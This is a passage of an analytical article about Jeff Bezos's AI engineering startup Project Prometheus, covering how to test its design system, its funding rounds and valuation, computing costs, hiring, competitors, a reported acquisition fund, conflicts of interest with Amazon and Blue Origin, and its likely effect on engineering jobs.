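Space Daily reports that Ingenuity's four blades turned at about 2,400 revolutions per minute, nearly five times as fast as a passenger helicopter's main rotor. With C at 0.6, the chord is about 10 cm. In Earth's air, at the same speed, a chord of a millimetre would be enough. The blades could not go much faster because their tips were already moving at about 150 metres per second. Drag rises steeply as a blade approaches the speed of sound, which is only about 240 metres per second on Mars.

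This estimate needs only one line of algebra, so it is not very impressive in itself that the system can calculate a chord. Many of JPL's harder problems came after that. Blades flap up and down as they turn, and thin air does little to damp the motion, so JPL had to make them unusually stiff to keep the helicopter controllable. It also had to keep the battery warm through nights as cold as −90 °C. 宇航猿 does not say whether the system's design dealt with either problem.

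### Reasoning or recall

The test shows that the system can take a short request, compare several kinds of aircraft and choose a sensible one. Because the problem has a known answer, the system's developers would have noticed a mistake such as choosing the aeroplane for a job that required hovering.

It is much less useful for testing whether the system can invent. Ingenuity flew 72 times, and its engineers published papers on its rotors, controls and tests. If the training data included those papers, the system could have learned which configuration worked and why the alternatives were worse. It could then have listed the quadrotor and the aeroplane and rejected them for the published reasons, and the result would have looked much the same as if it had weighed the options itself. A human engineer would also start by reading about Ingenuity, but nobody would call the resulting design an invention.

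The engineer's role makes the test even harder to interpret. The exact prompt is not public, but if it contained the words "Mars helicopter", it nearly gave away the answer. The engineer also knew the real design and could have unintentionally steered the system towards it when answering its questions.

The engineer could easily learn more by inventing a planet with its own gravity and air and asking for an aircraft to suit it. The formulas above predict some of the ways the design should change. For example, if the air is five times denser than on Mars and the thrust, rotor size and rotor speed stay the same, the blades need only a fifth of the chord. A system that kept producing something close to Ingenuity would be relying on memory. If the dimensions and configuration changed in the right ways, that would be decent evidence of reasoning, although the aircraft would still exist only on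 paper.

### A test with new requirements and real parts

Testing whether the system designs better than engineers do would take more work. A valve would be a good product to start with because it is quick to make. An independent laboratory could specify a valve that no company sells, setting its pressure, temperature, maximum weight, opening speed and the number of times it must open without leaking. The laboratory would keep the specification secret until the test began, so that neither the system nor the engineers could have seen a solution.

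Prometheus's system and an experienced human team would then receive the same requirement and the same budget. The budget has to cover computing as well as salaries, or the system could win by using more machines. The human team should have the best commercial software, since customers would otherwise use it. A second team with a general language model and a good solver would show whether Prometheus's specialised models add anything. The laboratory would answer questions from every side in writing and share the answers with all of them.

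One workshop would make several copies of each valve, and technicians would measure them without knowing who had designed which. If a valve failed, its designers could revise it, but the extra time would count toward their total and the cost of new parts would come out of their budget. The main result would be how much time and money each side needed to produce a valve that passed every test. Recording the time to the first design file as well would show how much of the twelve-hour advantage remains after manufacturing.

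One valve would not be enough, because if the system and the human team were equally good, the system would have an even chance of winning. It would have only one chance in 32 of winning five contests in a row. The five requirements should also differ widely, because a system could win five contests over similar valves and still be no better than an engineer at designing a pump.

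## Funding, computers, staff and competitors

Bezos said at the Semafor conference in November that Prometheus had raised about $14.5 billion in total, according to 宇航猿. That is about $58 million per employee, for a staff of about 250. The company has no products on sale yet.

Earlier reports of its funding add up to a good deal more:

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (reported) | $6.2 billion | Not published |
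| April 2026 (reported) | $10 billion | About $38 billion |
| June 2026 (announced) | $12 billion | About $41 billion |

The three amounts come to $28.2 billion, nearly twice Bezos's total.

### Why the rounds do not add up

The April and June figures almost certainly describe one round. Startups usually label their main funding rounds with letters, and Axios called the $6.2 billion round Series A and the $12 billion round Series B, leaving no letter for a separate round in April. On launch day Faber said on CNBC that Prometheus was "raising its Series B round to $12 billion", which suggests the round had started smaller. JPMorgan and BlackRock also appear in both accounts. *Project Prometheus*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, reports that the round closed in April, so Prometheus may have let in more investors afterwards.

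The valuations fit this explanation. A pre-money valuation is the price investors put on a company before they add their money, and a post-money valuation includes the new money. BCP Newsletter gave the $38 billion as post-money, but it is a weak source because it was offering its readers a chance to invest in the $10 billion round. If it was right, investors valued the company at $28 billion before the round. Another $2 billion at the same share price would bring the post-money valuation to $40 billion (28 + 12). Faber's figure in June was "roughly" $41 billion, and the later investors may have paid slightly more per share.

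Even with April and June counted as one round, the reported funding comes to $18.2 billion ($6.2 billion plus $12 billion), which is $3.7 billion more than Bezos's total. 宇航猿 writes that the June figure includes some funding arranged earlier, but gives no details. A common arrangement, in which investors give a startup money in advance and receive their shares when the next round sets a price, would explain the difference. If $3.7 billion of the money reported in November 2025 became Series B shares this way, adding the reported amounts counts it twice, and the real total is $14.5 billion.

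Only $2.5 billion would then belong to the first round alone. Bajaj's offer letter to Anandkumar and Jenik in late 2024 mentioned a similar amount, more than $2 billion in committed funding rounds, though this may be a coincidence. Another possibility is that investors promised part of the $6.2 billion but never paid it.

### Who owns the company

Axios, CNBC and Hoffman all give the $41 billion without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. It is probably post-money, because journalists usually mean that, and the Axios headline describes the company as "now worth" this amount. In that case, the investors in the Series B hold

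12 / 41 = 29%

of the company. If the figure were pre-money, they would hold 12 / (41 + 12), or 23%. Outsiders hold less than either percentage, because Bezos invested in the round too. And if $3.7 billion of the $12 billion was older money, the remaining $8.3 billion bought only about 20%.

The other named investors are the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, the asset manager BlackRock, and the investment firms DST Global and Arch Venture Partners. Of these, Arch has been involved the longest. Foresite Labs' *Prometheus Raises $12 Billion at a $41 Billion Valuation* describes Prometheus as incubated with Arch in 2024.

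According to Sacra, Prometheus sought funding mainly outside Silicon Valley, from private equity firms and from sovereign wealth funds with large holdings in physical industries. Funds from the Middle East and Singapore took part in discussions, but none are on the published lists of investors. Bezos told CNBC that he and Bajaj had looked for investors who were interested in improving manufacturing and could help with it. Banks and asset managers lend to manufacturers or own shares in them, so they could probably introduce Prometheus to customers.

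How much of the money came from Bezos is not public. He was the largest backer of the Series A and agreed when Faber said he had contributed "much" of it, but he could still have put in well under half. Calculating his stake would also require the round's valuation and the number of shares he received as a co-founder.

A $3 billion investment would have bought Bezos 30% of the company at a post-money valuation of $10 billion, but only 15% at $20 billion. The Series B investors then received new shares amounting to 29% of the company, which would have reduced his stake to about 21% or 11%, not counting any shares he bought in that round.

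Bezos has paid for Blue Origin by selling Amazon shares (GeekWire, 2026), and could presumably have funded Prometheus the same way. Other investors take some of the control and profit, but they also bear part of the loss if the company fails.

### Why computing takes so much of the money

Most of the $12 billion will reportedly go to computing infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *Jeff Bezos' Prometheus raises $12B to accelerate industrial engineering projects*). Bezos named two large expenses, computing and creating data. These overlap a great deal because the company creates most of its data by running simulations.

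By a rough calculation, the bill for simulations could reach billions of dollars. Huang and Stuart's simulation of the air around one car took about 457 core-hours (hours of work by a single processor core). Prometheus has not published what it pays for computing, but at an assumed 4 cents per core-hour, that simulation would cost $18. A training set of 100,000 such simulations would cost $1.8 million, a small sum for this company. But Bezos said there are "literally thousands" of manufacturing processes. A training set of that size for each of 1,000 processes would cost $1.8 billion, and simulations of melting or bending metal could easily cost more than simulations of air.

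Training the models is an additional cost. AI developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. Renting 100,000 of them at $3 an hour each costs about $2.6 billion a year. Together with the simulations, this would use about 30% of the $14.5 billion in a year. Fewer GPUs would cost much less, and nobody outside the company knows how large its models are.

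Hoffman reports that Prometheus runs its own large GPU cluster and buys more capacity from other providers. Bezos told CNBC in June that the company had enough computing power for now but would need more. He said computing power was so scarce that "you get it where you can".

Bajaj has confirmed that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is one of Prometheus's computing suppliers. Bezos had earlier said only that it was easy to imagine Prometheus as an AWS customer, and that any deal would be at arm's length, meaning on terms that two unrelated companies would agree to. Outsiders can't check the terms without seeing the contracts. If computing stays scarce, getting capacity ahead of other customers could be worth as much to Prometheus as a discount.

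### From 100 employees to 250

Datamation's *Jeff Bezos Launches $6.2B AI Startup Project Prometheus*, citing the New York Times, reported nearly 100 recruits in November 2025. Bezos said the number was 150 in June 2026, and by that November it was about 250. Hiring therefore rose from about seven people a month to about 20.

The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI*, which draws on the Financial Times, reported that the company employed "hundreds" in the spring of 2026. Bezos later gave a more precise figure of 150, so "hundreds" was probably an exaggeration.

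Many of the AI researchers came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. 宇航猿 also lists engineers with backgrounds in aerospace, chemistry, materials, marine engineering and energy. Others on its list came from the self-driving company Waymo, the Red Bull Formula 1 team's technology arm, and the division of Epic Games that makes its game engine. The game developers' experience is relevant because a game engine has to display complicated three-dimensional objects and calculate their movements in a fraction of a second.

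The best-known recruit is Kyle Kosic, who joined from OpenAI in early 2026 to run the computing infrastructure. According to 宇航猿, he has committed a large part of the company's funding to buying computing power. He led the infrastructure behind Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to The Decoder.

That may be a little too much credit. Mathews (2024), in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*, reports that Kosic was one of xAI's first 11 employees and left in April 2024. Musk announced the start of training on Colossus that July, so Kosic must have worked on the preparations and left before the machine was running. Still, few people have planned a computer of that size.

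Prometheus also gained staff by buying General Agents, a small AI company. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025), which relies on reporting by Wired, dates the purchase to June 2025, shortly after one of the founders attended an AI event hosted by Bajaj. 宇航猿 dates it to November 2025, which is when the news came out. The price is unknown. A "handful" of employees moved to Prometheus, including the founders, Sherjil Ozair, formerly of DeepMind, and William Guss, formerly of OpenAI.

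General Agents had developed Ace, an AI agent that operates a computer with the mouse and keyboard. In demonstrations it edited videos, copied data between programs and booked places to stay. SiliconANGLE noticed that Ace's models used a design common in robotics and concluded that industrial robots were probably part of Prometheus's plans. Bezos has since denied that they are.

Sacra has a more convincing explanation. Manufacturers use separate programs for CAD, simulation, purchasing and production records, and these rarely connect well. An agent that can use all of them through the screen could take a shape from the CAD program, set up the simulation and file the result, without each software company having to build an integration. This would suit Prometheus, because Bajaj expects aircraft and engine makers to keep their CAD systems. But an agent that clicks the wrong button in a simulation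 program could produce a wrong answer that looks plausible, so engineers would need a record of every setting it chose.

### Defence advisers and a warehouse in Oakland

The company's advisers include the chief scientist for the US Army's ground systems and Chase Johnson, a former lawyer at the defence technology company Anduril. 宇航猿 takes this as a clear sign that Prometheus means to enter the defence industry. The suspicion is reasonable, since armed forces buy many of the complex machines that the founders talk about, and military vehicles take years to design. But appointing advisers takes little commitment, and none of the reports mentions a defence contract.

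In August 2026 Prometheus leased part of the former American Steel complex in West Oakland, across the bay from its San Francisco headquarters. The space covers about 9,300 square metres. 宇航猿 reports that the company chose it for its heavy industrial power supply, which could run furnaces and machine tools, or a moderate number of GPUs. If Prometheus installed machines there, it could make parts, compare them with its predictions, and collect some of the measurements that simulation can't supply.

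KALW's *Jeff Bezos-led AI company leases warehouse in West Oakland* (2026) reported reactions from the neighbourhood. Paul Freedman, the chief executive of a baseball team that plays a few blocks away, was pleased that a warehouse empty for years would bring well-paid jobs. Veronica Eady, who runs a local environmental group, first wanted to see a broader plan covering infrastructure and public health. Industry has long harmed the area. Neither could know how many jobs to expect, and Prometheus did not respond to KALW before the broadcast.

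### The competitors

Several younger companies want to use AI for parts of the same work, and established software companies already sell to most of the engineers Prometheus hopes to have as customers.

| Company | Main product | Customers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Tools to design, simulate and plan the manufacture of many kinds of product | None announced; Blue Origin has tested the tools | About $14.5 billion in total by November 2026 |
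| Periodic Labs | AI combined with robotic laboratories, to find new materials | Industrial research teams, including one at a chip manufacturer | $300 million in autumn 2025 |
| P-1 AI | An AI engineer that works with existing engineering software | Industrial companies, starting with data centre cooling | $23 million in April 2025 |
| Neural Concept | Surrogate models and design software for three-dimensional parts | Carmakers, aerospace companies and their suppliers | $100 million in December 2025 |
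| PhysicsX | Surrogate models and software that automates simulation | Manufacturers in aerospace, cars, chips and energy | $135 million in June 2025 |
| Siemens, Synopsys, Cadence and Autodesk | CAD programs, chip design software and solvers, now with AI features | Manufacturers and chip designers worldwide | Mainly their own sales and the stock market |

The four rounds for the smaller companies add up to about $560 million, less than 4% of what Prometheus has raised, though some of these startups may have raised more since the dates shown. The difference is partly due to their aims. A company that sells surrogate models of car parts can train each one on a customer's own simulations and doesn't need a general model of physics.

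Neural Concept and PhysicsX are the closest rivals in technology, and they already have paying customers. They can learn from those customers which predictions engineers trust and which they ignore, while Prometheus can learn only from its own staff and Blue Origin. P-1 AI is closest in its ambition to automate the engineer's whole job, but it relies more on existing engineering software. Anandkumar and Jenik's company, Accelerated Understanding, is another rival that, like Prometheus, is betting on a general model.

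Periodic Labs competes with Prometheus less than the news coverage suggests. For example, a turbine designer could use an alloy that Periodic Labs discovered and shape the blade with Prometheus's tools. 宇航猿 reports that Bezos has personally invested in Periodic Labs.

Sacra considers the robotics companies Physical Intelligence and Skild AI the most direct equivalents of Prometheus. That comparison makes sense only if Prometheus is building AI for robots. Bezos has also invested in Physical Intelligence, so he has a stake in AI for robots even if Prometheus doesn't build it.

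The established companies are probably the harder competition. A manufacturer that has used the same solver for 20 years knows where it makes errors, and regulators have seen results from it before. Siemens, which works with the chip company Nvidia on factory simulation, has contracts and contacts that Prometheus would have to build from nothing. Sacra reports that engineering software companies put AI assistants into their 2026 products, along with models that combine physics with learned patterns. According to Deutscher, some of their tools also check whether a part complies with regulations. These companies could keep their customers even if Prometheus's technology were somewhat better, as long as the difference was too small to give customers a reason to switch.

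Synopsys bought Ansys, a leading maker of simulation software, for about $35 billion in 2025. Ansys had sales of about $2.5 billion a year, and engineers at most large manufacturers used its software. A year later, investors valued Prometheus at $41 billion, though it had no sales. They must expect it to become much larger than a simulation company, or to take a good part of what manufacturers now spend on engineering work itself.

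### Is it Bezos's name that draws the money?

Hoffman reports a more sceptical explanation for the valuation. Since the founders say so little about the technology, critics may argue that Bezos is using his clout to attract institutions afraid of missing out on AI.

Bezos's name was part of the pitch to investors in 2024, before the company had much to show. BCP Newsletter introduced its offer as a share in "Jeff Bezos's newly launched AI company" and told readers that the allocation was limited. It also wrote that the models would learn from "robotics interactions", although Bezos says the company is not building robots. Anyone who invested because of that description was relying more on the founder than on an understanding of the product.

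In most funding rounds, a lead investor examines the company closely and negotiates the terms, and the others follow. Sacra reports that the April round had no lead, while BCP Newsletter lists BlackRock and JPMorgan as leads. If Sacra is right, it is less certain that any outsider bargained hard over the $38 billion valuation.

On the other hand, investors were paying high prices for other AI companies without Bezos. Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Bezos is putting $6.2 billion—and himself as co-CEO*, compares Prometheus with Thinking Machines, which had raised $2 billion, and Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, both founded by former leaders of OpenAI. Investors in those companies were also betting on people, but ones known for building AI. Large institutions may have seen test results that are not public. Bezos also put his own money into both of Prometheus's funding rounds, so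 he would share in any losses. His name probably increased the amount raised and the price investors paid, but it is not evidence that the technology works.

### A bubble and a falling market

In October 2025, Bezos said that AI was in an "industrial" bubble, as opposed to a financial one, which he considers much worse. He thinks an industrial bubble "can even be good" because society keeps the useful inventions after the weaker companies fail.

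An investor in a particular company can take little comfort from this argument, which is about society. Many companies in the biotechnology bubble, Bezos's example, went bankrupt or sold for a fraction of their starting value. Prometheus could fail in the same way, and the public might not gain as much as it did from those companies' drugs. A drug company's patents and trial results are largely public, whereas Prometheus keeps its models and data private. Unless a buyer kept using them, most of the benefit would come from what Prometheus's engineers had learned and took to their next jobs.

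Market conditions have worsened since the June announcement. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and what they would earn from it. When Tiarsmith wrote about the Semafor talk on 20 November, Amazon's shares were down almost 6% over the week.

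None of this takes away money that Prometheus has already received, and as a private company it has no daily share price. How soon the market affects it depends on its spending, which is not public. At $3 billion a year, $14.5 billion would last almost five years, and at $7 billion about two. In June Bezos said he was not yet thinking about a Series C and that it was too early to consider a stock market listing. He also called Prometheus "a capital-intensive start-up", so it will probably need another round before its sales can pay for its computing.

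A lower valuation would make the existing owners give up much more of the company in that round. Suppose Prometheus needs another $10 billion. If investors value it at $41 billion before the round, they receive 10 / 51, or about 20% of the company. If they value it at $20 billion, they receive 10 / 30, or about 33%. Employees who hold shares or options would lose too, which would make it easier for competitors to hire them.

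Prometheus is better protected than most startups because Bezos could pay for it himself, as he has for Blue Origin. But much of his wealth is in Amazon shares, which tend to fall when investors lose confidence in AI, and that is when Prometheus might need his money most.

A longer slump could also help the company if other AI developers cut their orders, making computing cheaper and experienced researchers easier to hire. That had not clearly happened by late November. Tiarsmith reports that AWS's revenue rose 39% in the latest quarter, to $45.98 billion, and that Amazon was spending roughly $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. So Prometheus may have to raise its next round of funding from more cautious investors while still competing with much larger companies for the same chips.

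## Stakes in manufacturers and ties to Amazon and Blue Origin

Besides selling tools, Prometheus may earn money by owning stakes in the manufacturers that use them. Newspapers reported such a plan early in 2026, months before Bezos discussed it publicly. He has since described a more modest version.

### Reports of a $100 billion fund

According to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*, the Financial Times reported in late February 2026 that Prometheus was seeking tens of billions of dollars to buy businesses disrupted by AI and would use the technology to improve their profit margins. A holding company would make the purchases. Yim reported in *Jeff Bezos' $30bln AI lab seeks industrial sector deals, FT reports* that Prometheus was in early talks about the holding company with sovereign wealth funds, including Abu Dhabi's. Bezos was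 also talking to JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about money from the bank's $10 billion fund for strengthening American supply chains.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 19 March that Bezos was seeking $100 billion for a fund to buy companies in sectors such as chipmaking, defence and aerospace. It relied on investor documents and people familiar with the effort, according to Bloomberg's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026). Bezos planned to use Prometheus's technology to make the companies more efficient and profitable. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Seeking $100 Billion to Buy Manufacturing Companies* quotes the Journal as saying that some investment firms were already doing something similar in accounting and property management.

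The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical* describes the acquisition targets as industrial, engineering, design and manufacturing firms that Prometheus's own technology could disrupt. An engineering firm that bills by the hour would lose most of its revenue if AI did the same work in a tenth of the time. A buyer might then get the firm cheaply, along with its customers and its records of past projects. A buyer that also controlled the AI would have a better idea than the seller of how soon the firm's revenue could fall.

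According to Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026), only SoftBank's Vision Fund had ever raised anything close to $100 billion privately, and it had depended heavily on Middle Eastern governments. Their money could cause difficulties here because a US government committee reviews foreign investments in defence and chip companies for national security risks. The review is generally easier for foreign investors who get no control and no access to the technology.

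Axios could not establish whether the fund would belong to Prometheus, or whether only the fund's companies would get Prometheus's tools. The Journal described the fund's purpose as speeding up automation, but Axios's sources said it was to improve prototyping and other work before production, without laying off factory workers.

Other AI companies were looking for a similar way into established businesses. That month, The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing a joint venture with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and that OpenAI appeared to be doing the same with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital. Those firms already own many companies that could become customers, whereas Bezos's reported fund would have had to buy companies first. None of the reports names a company the fund had bought or an investor who had committed money.

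### What Bezos has said

Bezos first addressed the plan in his June interview with CNBC. He said "we may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from the technology and then help them improve their manufacturing. He added that the plan was "still in work". Faber had asked whether Prometheus or a separate company would do the investing, but Bezos did not say. When Faber suggested this was a private equity approach, Bezos said he wasn't sure he would frame it that way.

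He and Bajaj would not discuss the subject with Hoffman that day. She wrote that they had been raising money to buy industrial giants or build competitors from scratch, and compared the plan to Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built. Axios made a better comparison in March, when it likened the fund to a private equity "rollup", in which an investor buys many companies in one industry and runs them all by a new method. Berkshire is known for leaving its companies' managers alone, but this plan would only work if the managers changed how their engineers design things.

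In November Bezos gave priority to working with customers. According to 宇航猿, Prometheus would work with thousands of outside companies and invest in some of the traditional firms that use its tools, so that it shares in their growth. This is much more modest than buying industrial giants, but he may not have given up the larger plan. He did not confirm the $100 billion in the June interviews, and 宇航猿 still called it a rumour in November.

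### A licence compared with a stake

Suppose a manufacturer has $1 billion in sales and $100 million in profit a year, and Prometheus's tools save it $50 million a year, for instance by letting it build fewer prototypes. These figures are invented and ignore tax.

If the manufacturer pays Prometheus $5 million a year for a licence, it keeps $45 million of the $50 million saving. Prometheus may have to spend some of its $5 million on fitting the tools into the manufacturer's design process and safety documents. Sacra expects this to be substantial work, for which Prometheus could charge separately.

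Now suppose that Prometheus owns 20% of the manufacturer and charges no licence fee. Profit rises to $150 million, and Prometheus's share is $30 million. It would have received $20 million without the tools, so the tools earn it $10 million, twice as much as the licence.

But Prometheus has to buy the stake. If investors value the manufacturer at ten times its profit, or $1 billion, a 20% stake costs $200 million. The same money would rent about 7,600 GPUs for a year at $3 an hour each. If investors still paid ten times the higher profit, the stake would be worth $300 million, a gain of $100 million, which equals 20 years of licence fees.

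Things could also go less well:

| What happens | Manufacturer's yearly profit, before any licence fee | Yearly income from a licence | Yearly share of profit from a 20% stake | Value of the stake, bought for $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the whole $50 million saving | $150 million | $5 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| Competition forces it to pass $40 million on to its customers | $110 million | $5 million | $22 million | $220 million |
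| The tools save nothing | $100 million | $5 million until it cancels | $20 million | $200 million |
| The tools save $50 million, but a slump costs it $80 million | $70 million | $5 million | $14 million | $140 million |

In the slump, Prometheus loses $60 million on paper even though its tools work perfectly. Under a licence, the customer would have kept paying as long as it stayed in business. It would also have paid in cash, while a manufacturer may keep its profit to build a new factory, which leaves Prometheus with a more valuable stake but no money for computing.

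The second row shows what may be the biggest problem for the November plan. If Prometheus sells the same tools to thousands of manufacturers, they can all cut their prices, and much of the saving will go to their customers. The tools then add only $2 million a year to Prometheus's share of the profit, less than half the licence fee. Bezos expects AI to benefit every company. "I literally mean every company," he said in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos is planning to raise $100 billion to speed up manufacturing* (2026). If he is right, owning one manufacturer rather than another would not be much of an advantage. Prometheus could protect its stakes by keeping the best tools for the companies it partly owns, but it would lose the licence fees it could charge everyone else for them.

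If the sellers also expect the tools to save $50 million, they will ask $300 million for the stake, and Prometheus will earn an ordinary 10% a year. To earn more, it would have to buy before the tools were proven, or buy from owners who did not believe in them.

Prometheus could more simply charge for results. If a manufacturer paid it 20% of the saving, Prometheus would receive the same $10 million a year without spending $200 million on shares. The two companies would have to agree on how much the tools had saved, though, which is hard if costs also change for other reasons. As a shareholder, Prometheus would get its share of any improvement without having to prove what caused it.

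### Who would own the stakes

Prometheus could not buy many stakes by itself. To earn $500 million a year from its tools, it would need either 100 licences like this one or stakes in 50 such manufacturers. The stakes would cost $10 billion, which is more than two-thirds of the money it has raised, and it needs most of the money raised for computing. This is probably why the reported plan involved a separate fund. With $100 billion, the fund could buy 100 of these manufacturers outright, though not the largest aerospace or chip companies.

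A separate fund would create its own conflict of interest. If it owned a whole manufacturer, every $1 million cut from the licence fee would move $1 million from Prometheus's shareholders to the fund's investors. Bezos and Bajaj could have interests in both, and the fund's terms might determine which paid them more. Prometheus's other investors would want someone independent to approve the fee. PYMNTS names one outside director, Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, who could object on their behalf unless Arch also invested in the fund.

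### A supplier that owns part of a rival

Manufacturers already have reasons to keep their data from Prometheus, and they would have another if it owned part of a competitor. Even if nobody copies a customer's files, the customer's questions can reveal plans that would be useful to its rivals. For example, a company that simulates hundreds of valves at twice its usual pressure is probably planning a new product.

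Prometheus would be more tempted to leak a customer's designs to a competitor if it owned a larger stake in that competitor. Suppose it licenses its tools to one valve maker for $5 million a year and owns 20% of another. If the customer designs a better valve and takes $10 million of yearly profit from the other company, Prometheus loses $2 million a year, well below the licence fee it would lose if the customer caught it leaking the design. If Prometheus owned all of the other company, it would lose $10 million a year, twice the fee. Other customers would also leave if they heard about a leak, so a company with thousands of licences has more reason to protect customers' designs than one that earns most of its money from its stakes.

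Beyond the risk of leaks, Prometheus could favor the company it partly owns by giving it new features first, quicker support or more computing time. It could also harm a customer by accident, if a model trained on that customer's designs suggested similar ones to another customer.

Amazon has faced this problem for years, because it sells its own products on a site where other companies sell theirs. In 2020 the Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about individual sellers to develop its own brands. Bezos told Congress that July that Amazon had a policy against this, but he could not guarantee that nobody had ever broken it. In 2022 Amazon gave the European Commission a binding promise not to use sellers' private data to compete with them.

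As that case suggests, a written policy may not reassure manufacturers. Prometheus could offer them stronger protection:

- run the tools on the customer's own computers, or in a cloud account that only the customer can unlock
- promise in the contract not to train shared models on the customer's designs, and let an outside auditor check
- keep the staff who manage the investments away from customer data, as banks separate their advisers from their traders
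- publish a list of its stakes, and tell customers before it invests in one of their competitors
- give up board seats and access to product plans at the companies it partly owns

American antitrust law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, but it does not stop a software supplier from owning shares in a customer's rival.

The first measure is the most convincing because it does not depend on anyone's good behaviour, but it would also deprive Prometheus of the records of failures and measurements that its models need most. None of the accounts of the founders' interviews mentions any of these safeguards. The closest the founders have come is Bajaj's statement that Prometheus can train its basic models without manufacturers' most secret processes. That means the company needs the data less, but it doesn't prevent the company from seeing what customers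 type in.

### Amazon as customer and supplier

Some of these conflicts exist even if Prometheus never buys a stake, because Bezos has large interests elsewhere. He is Amazon's executive chairman and one of its largest shareholders. He told CNBC that setting up data centres is a kind of manufacturing, and that Amazon or another large cloud company could use Prometheus's tools to improve them. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, so a rival chip designer might hesitate to give its plans to Prometheus.

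Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supplies some of Prometheus's computing. Bezos has promised that dealings between them would be at arm's length, which matters because he might gain from a discount. For example, if he owned 8% of Amazon and 15% of Prometheus, a $100 million undercharge by AWS would cost him $8 million through Amazon but gain him $15 million through Prometheus, while Amazon's other shareholders would lose $92 million. The sum is tiny for Amazon, but its directors have a duty to prevent such deals. American securities rules generally require a public company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, so Amazon's annual statement to shareholders in spring 2027 may show how much Prometheus spent with AWS in 2026.

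Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, a possible competitor to Prometheus. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to another $25 billion, 宇航猿 reports, and Anthropic committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. If general language models such as Anthropic's learn to do engineering with the help of solvers, Prometheus may lose customers while Amazon's investment gains value. Bezos's Amazon shares could then partly offset his losses on Prometheus, a protection its other investors lack unless they also own Amazon shares. Prometheus and Anthropic may also compete for scarce computing capacity from AWS, and Anthropic is by far the bigger customer.

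### Blue Origin and its rivals

In May 2026 Bezos said that Prometheus's tools would help companies like Blue Origin "immensely", according to GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time*. He said he had kept Prometheus outside Blue Origin and Amazon because it was a big idea that deserved "its own special focus". In June he told Axios that Blue Origin was a "case study for a customer of Prometheus".

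Blue Origin has since tried Prometheus's tools on two projects. Nobody has reported whether it paid for them or who owns the data from the trials. While Bezos was funding Blue Origin himself, overpaying for the tools would have cost mainly him and benefited Prometheus's other investors. If Blue Origin had outside shareholders, they would bear part of that cost. In July 2026 it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $130 billion, according to Fortune's *Blue Origin* news page. New investors would want to know that Blue Origin chose Prometheus's tools because they were the best available.

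Other rocket makers have the most reason to worry, because they would be giving their engine designs to a company whose co-chief executive founded their competitor and still spends a lot of time there. Separate ownership of the two companies doesn't solve this, since the same person could learn about the designs at one and make decisions at the other. Prometheus might still sell to them if they could run the tools on their own computers.

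### Would Bezos merge the companies?

At the Semafor conference, held while Elon Musk was merging his own companies, someone asked Bezos whether he would combine Prometheus with Amazon and Blue Origin. Bezos called it "such a funny idea" and added, "I don't see that right now," Tiarsmith reports. The words "right now" leave the possibility open, though executives rarely rule out a deal permanently.

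Amazon could easily afford to buy Prometheus, whose $41 billion valuation is less than a fifth of what Amazon is spending on capital projects this year. A merger would also end Prometheus's need to raise money for computing. But Bezos would be on both sides of the negotiation. Amazon's independent directors would have to show that they had not overpaid for a company without sales, and Prometheus's investors would want at least the price they paid in June.

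A merger would also make it harder to sell the tools. Companies that compete with Amazon in chips or cloud computing, or with Blue Origin in rockets, would have to buy from a competitor rather than from a separate company that Bezos co-leads. If Bezos wants thousands of outside manufacturers as customers, he has a commercial reason to keep Prometheus independent.

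## What faster engineering would do to jobs

Bezos expects AI to leave employers short of workers. He said so in May 2026 and again in June, including at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June. He thinks people have "endless" things they want to do and that AI will remove barriers that stop them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026). But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, half of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work.

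### The case for a labour shortage

Bezos has made the argument in pieces, in several interviews. Its steps are:

1. AI makes it much cheaper to turn an idea into a product, so people try many more ideas.
2. The new products and industries need workers.
3. Higher productivity lowers prices, including those of food and housing construction.
4. Families can then live well on less money, so some couples manage on one income and some people stop working overtime.
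5. Employers want more workers just as fewer people want to work, and labour becomes scarce.

Bajaj supports the second step. He told CNBC that invention is what really creates jobs and there will be more jobs in engineering and manufacturing.

The fourth step is less certain. Between 1950 and 2000, American output per person roughly tripled, yet the share of women in the labour force rose from about a third to 60%. Families used their higher productivity to buy more, and many added a second earner. But the working week had shortened considerably in the decades before 1950, so people do sometimes take part of the gain as free time.

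A household also goes from two earners to one when one of them is laid off, so a fall in the number of people working would not prove Bezos right. Wages would be a better test, because employers who are short of workers have to pay more.

Whether the prediction about prices holds depends on the product. Engineering is a small part of the price of food. Bezos told CNBC (2026) in May that rents are high because of zoning and slow building permits. Better design tools would not change the zoning.

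In the same interview, he compared AI to a bulldozer handed to a software engineer who has been digging out a basement with a shovel. But the engineer in his example is digging the basement of their own house, so they get the whole benefit of finishing early. Someone paid by the hour to dig other people's basements would need many more basements to dig to keep working the same hours.

### A hundred times as many projects

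Bezos told Hoffman that if 10 engineers could build in one year what now takes 100 engineers ten years, "you're just going to get way more things built". The number of engineering jobs depends on how many more:

engineering work = number of projects × engineer-years per project

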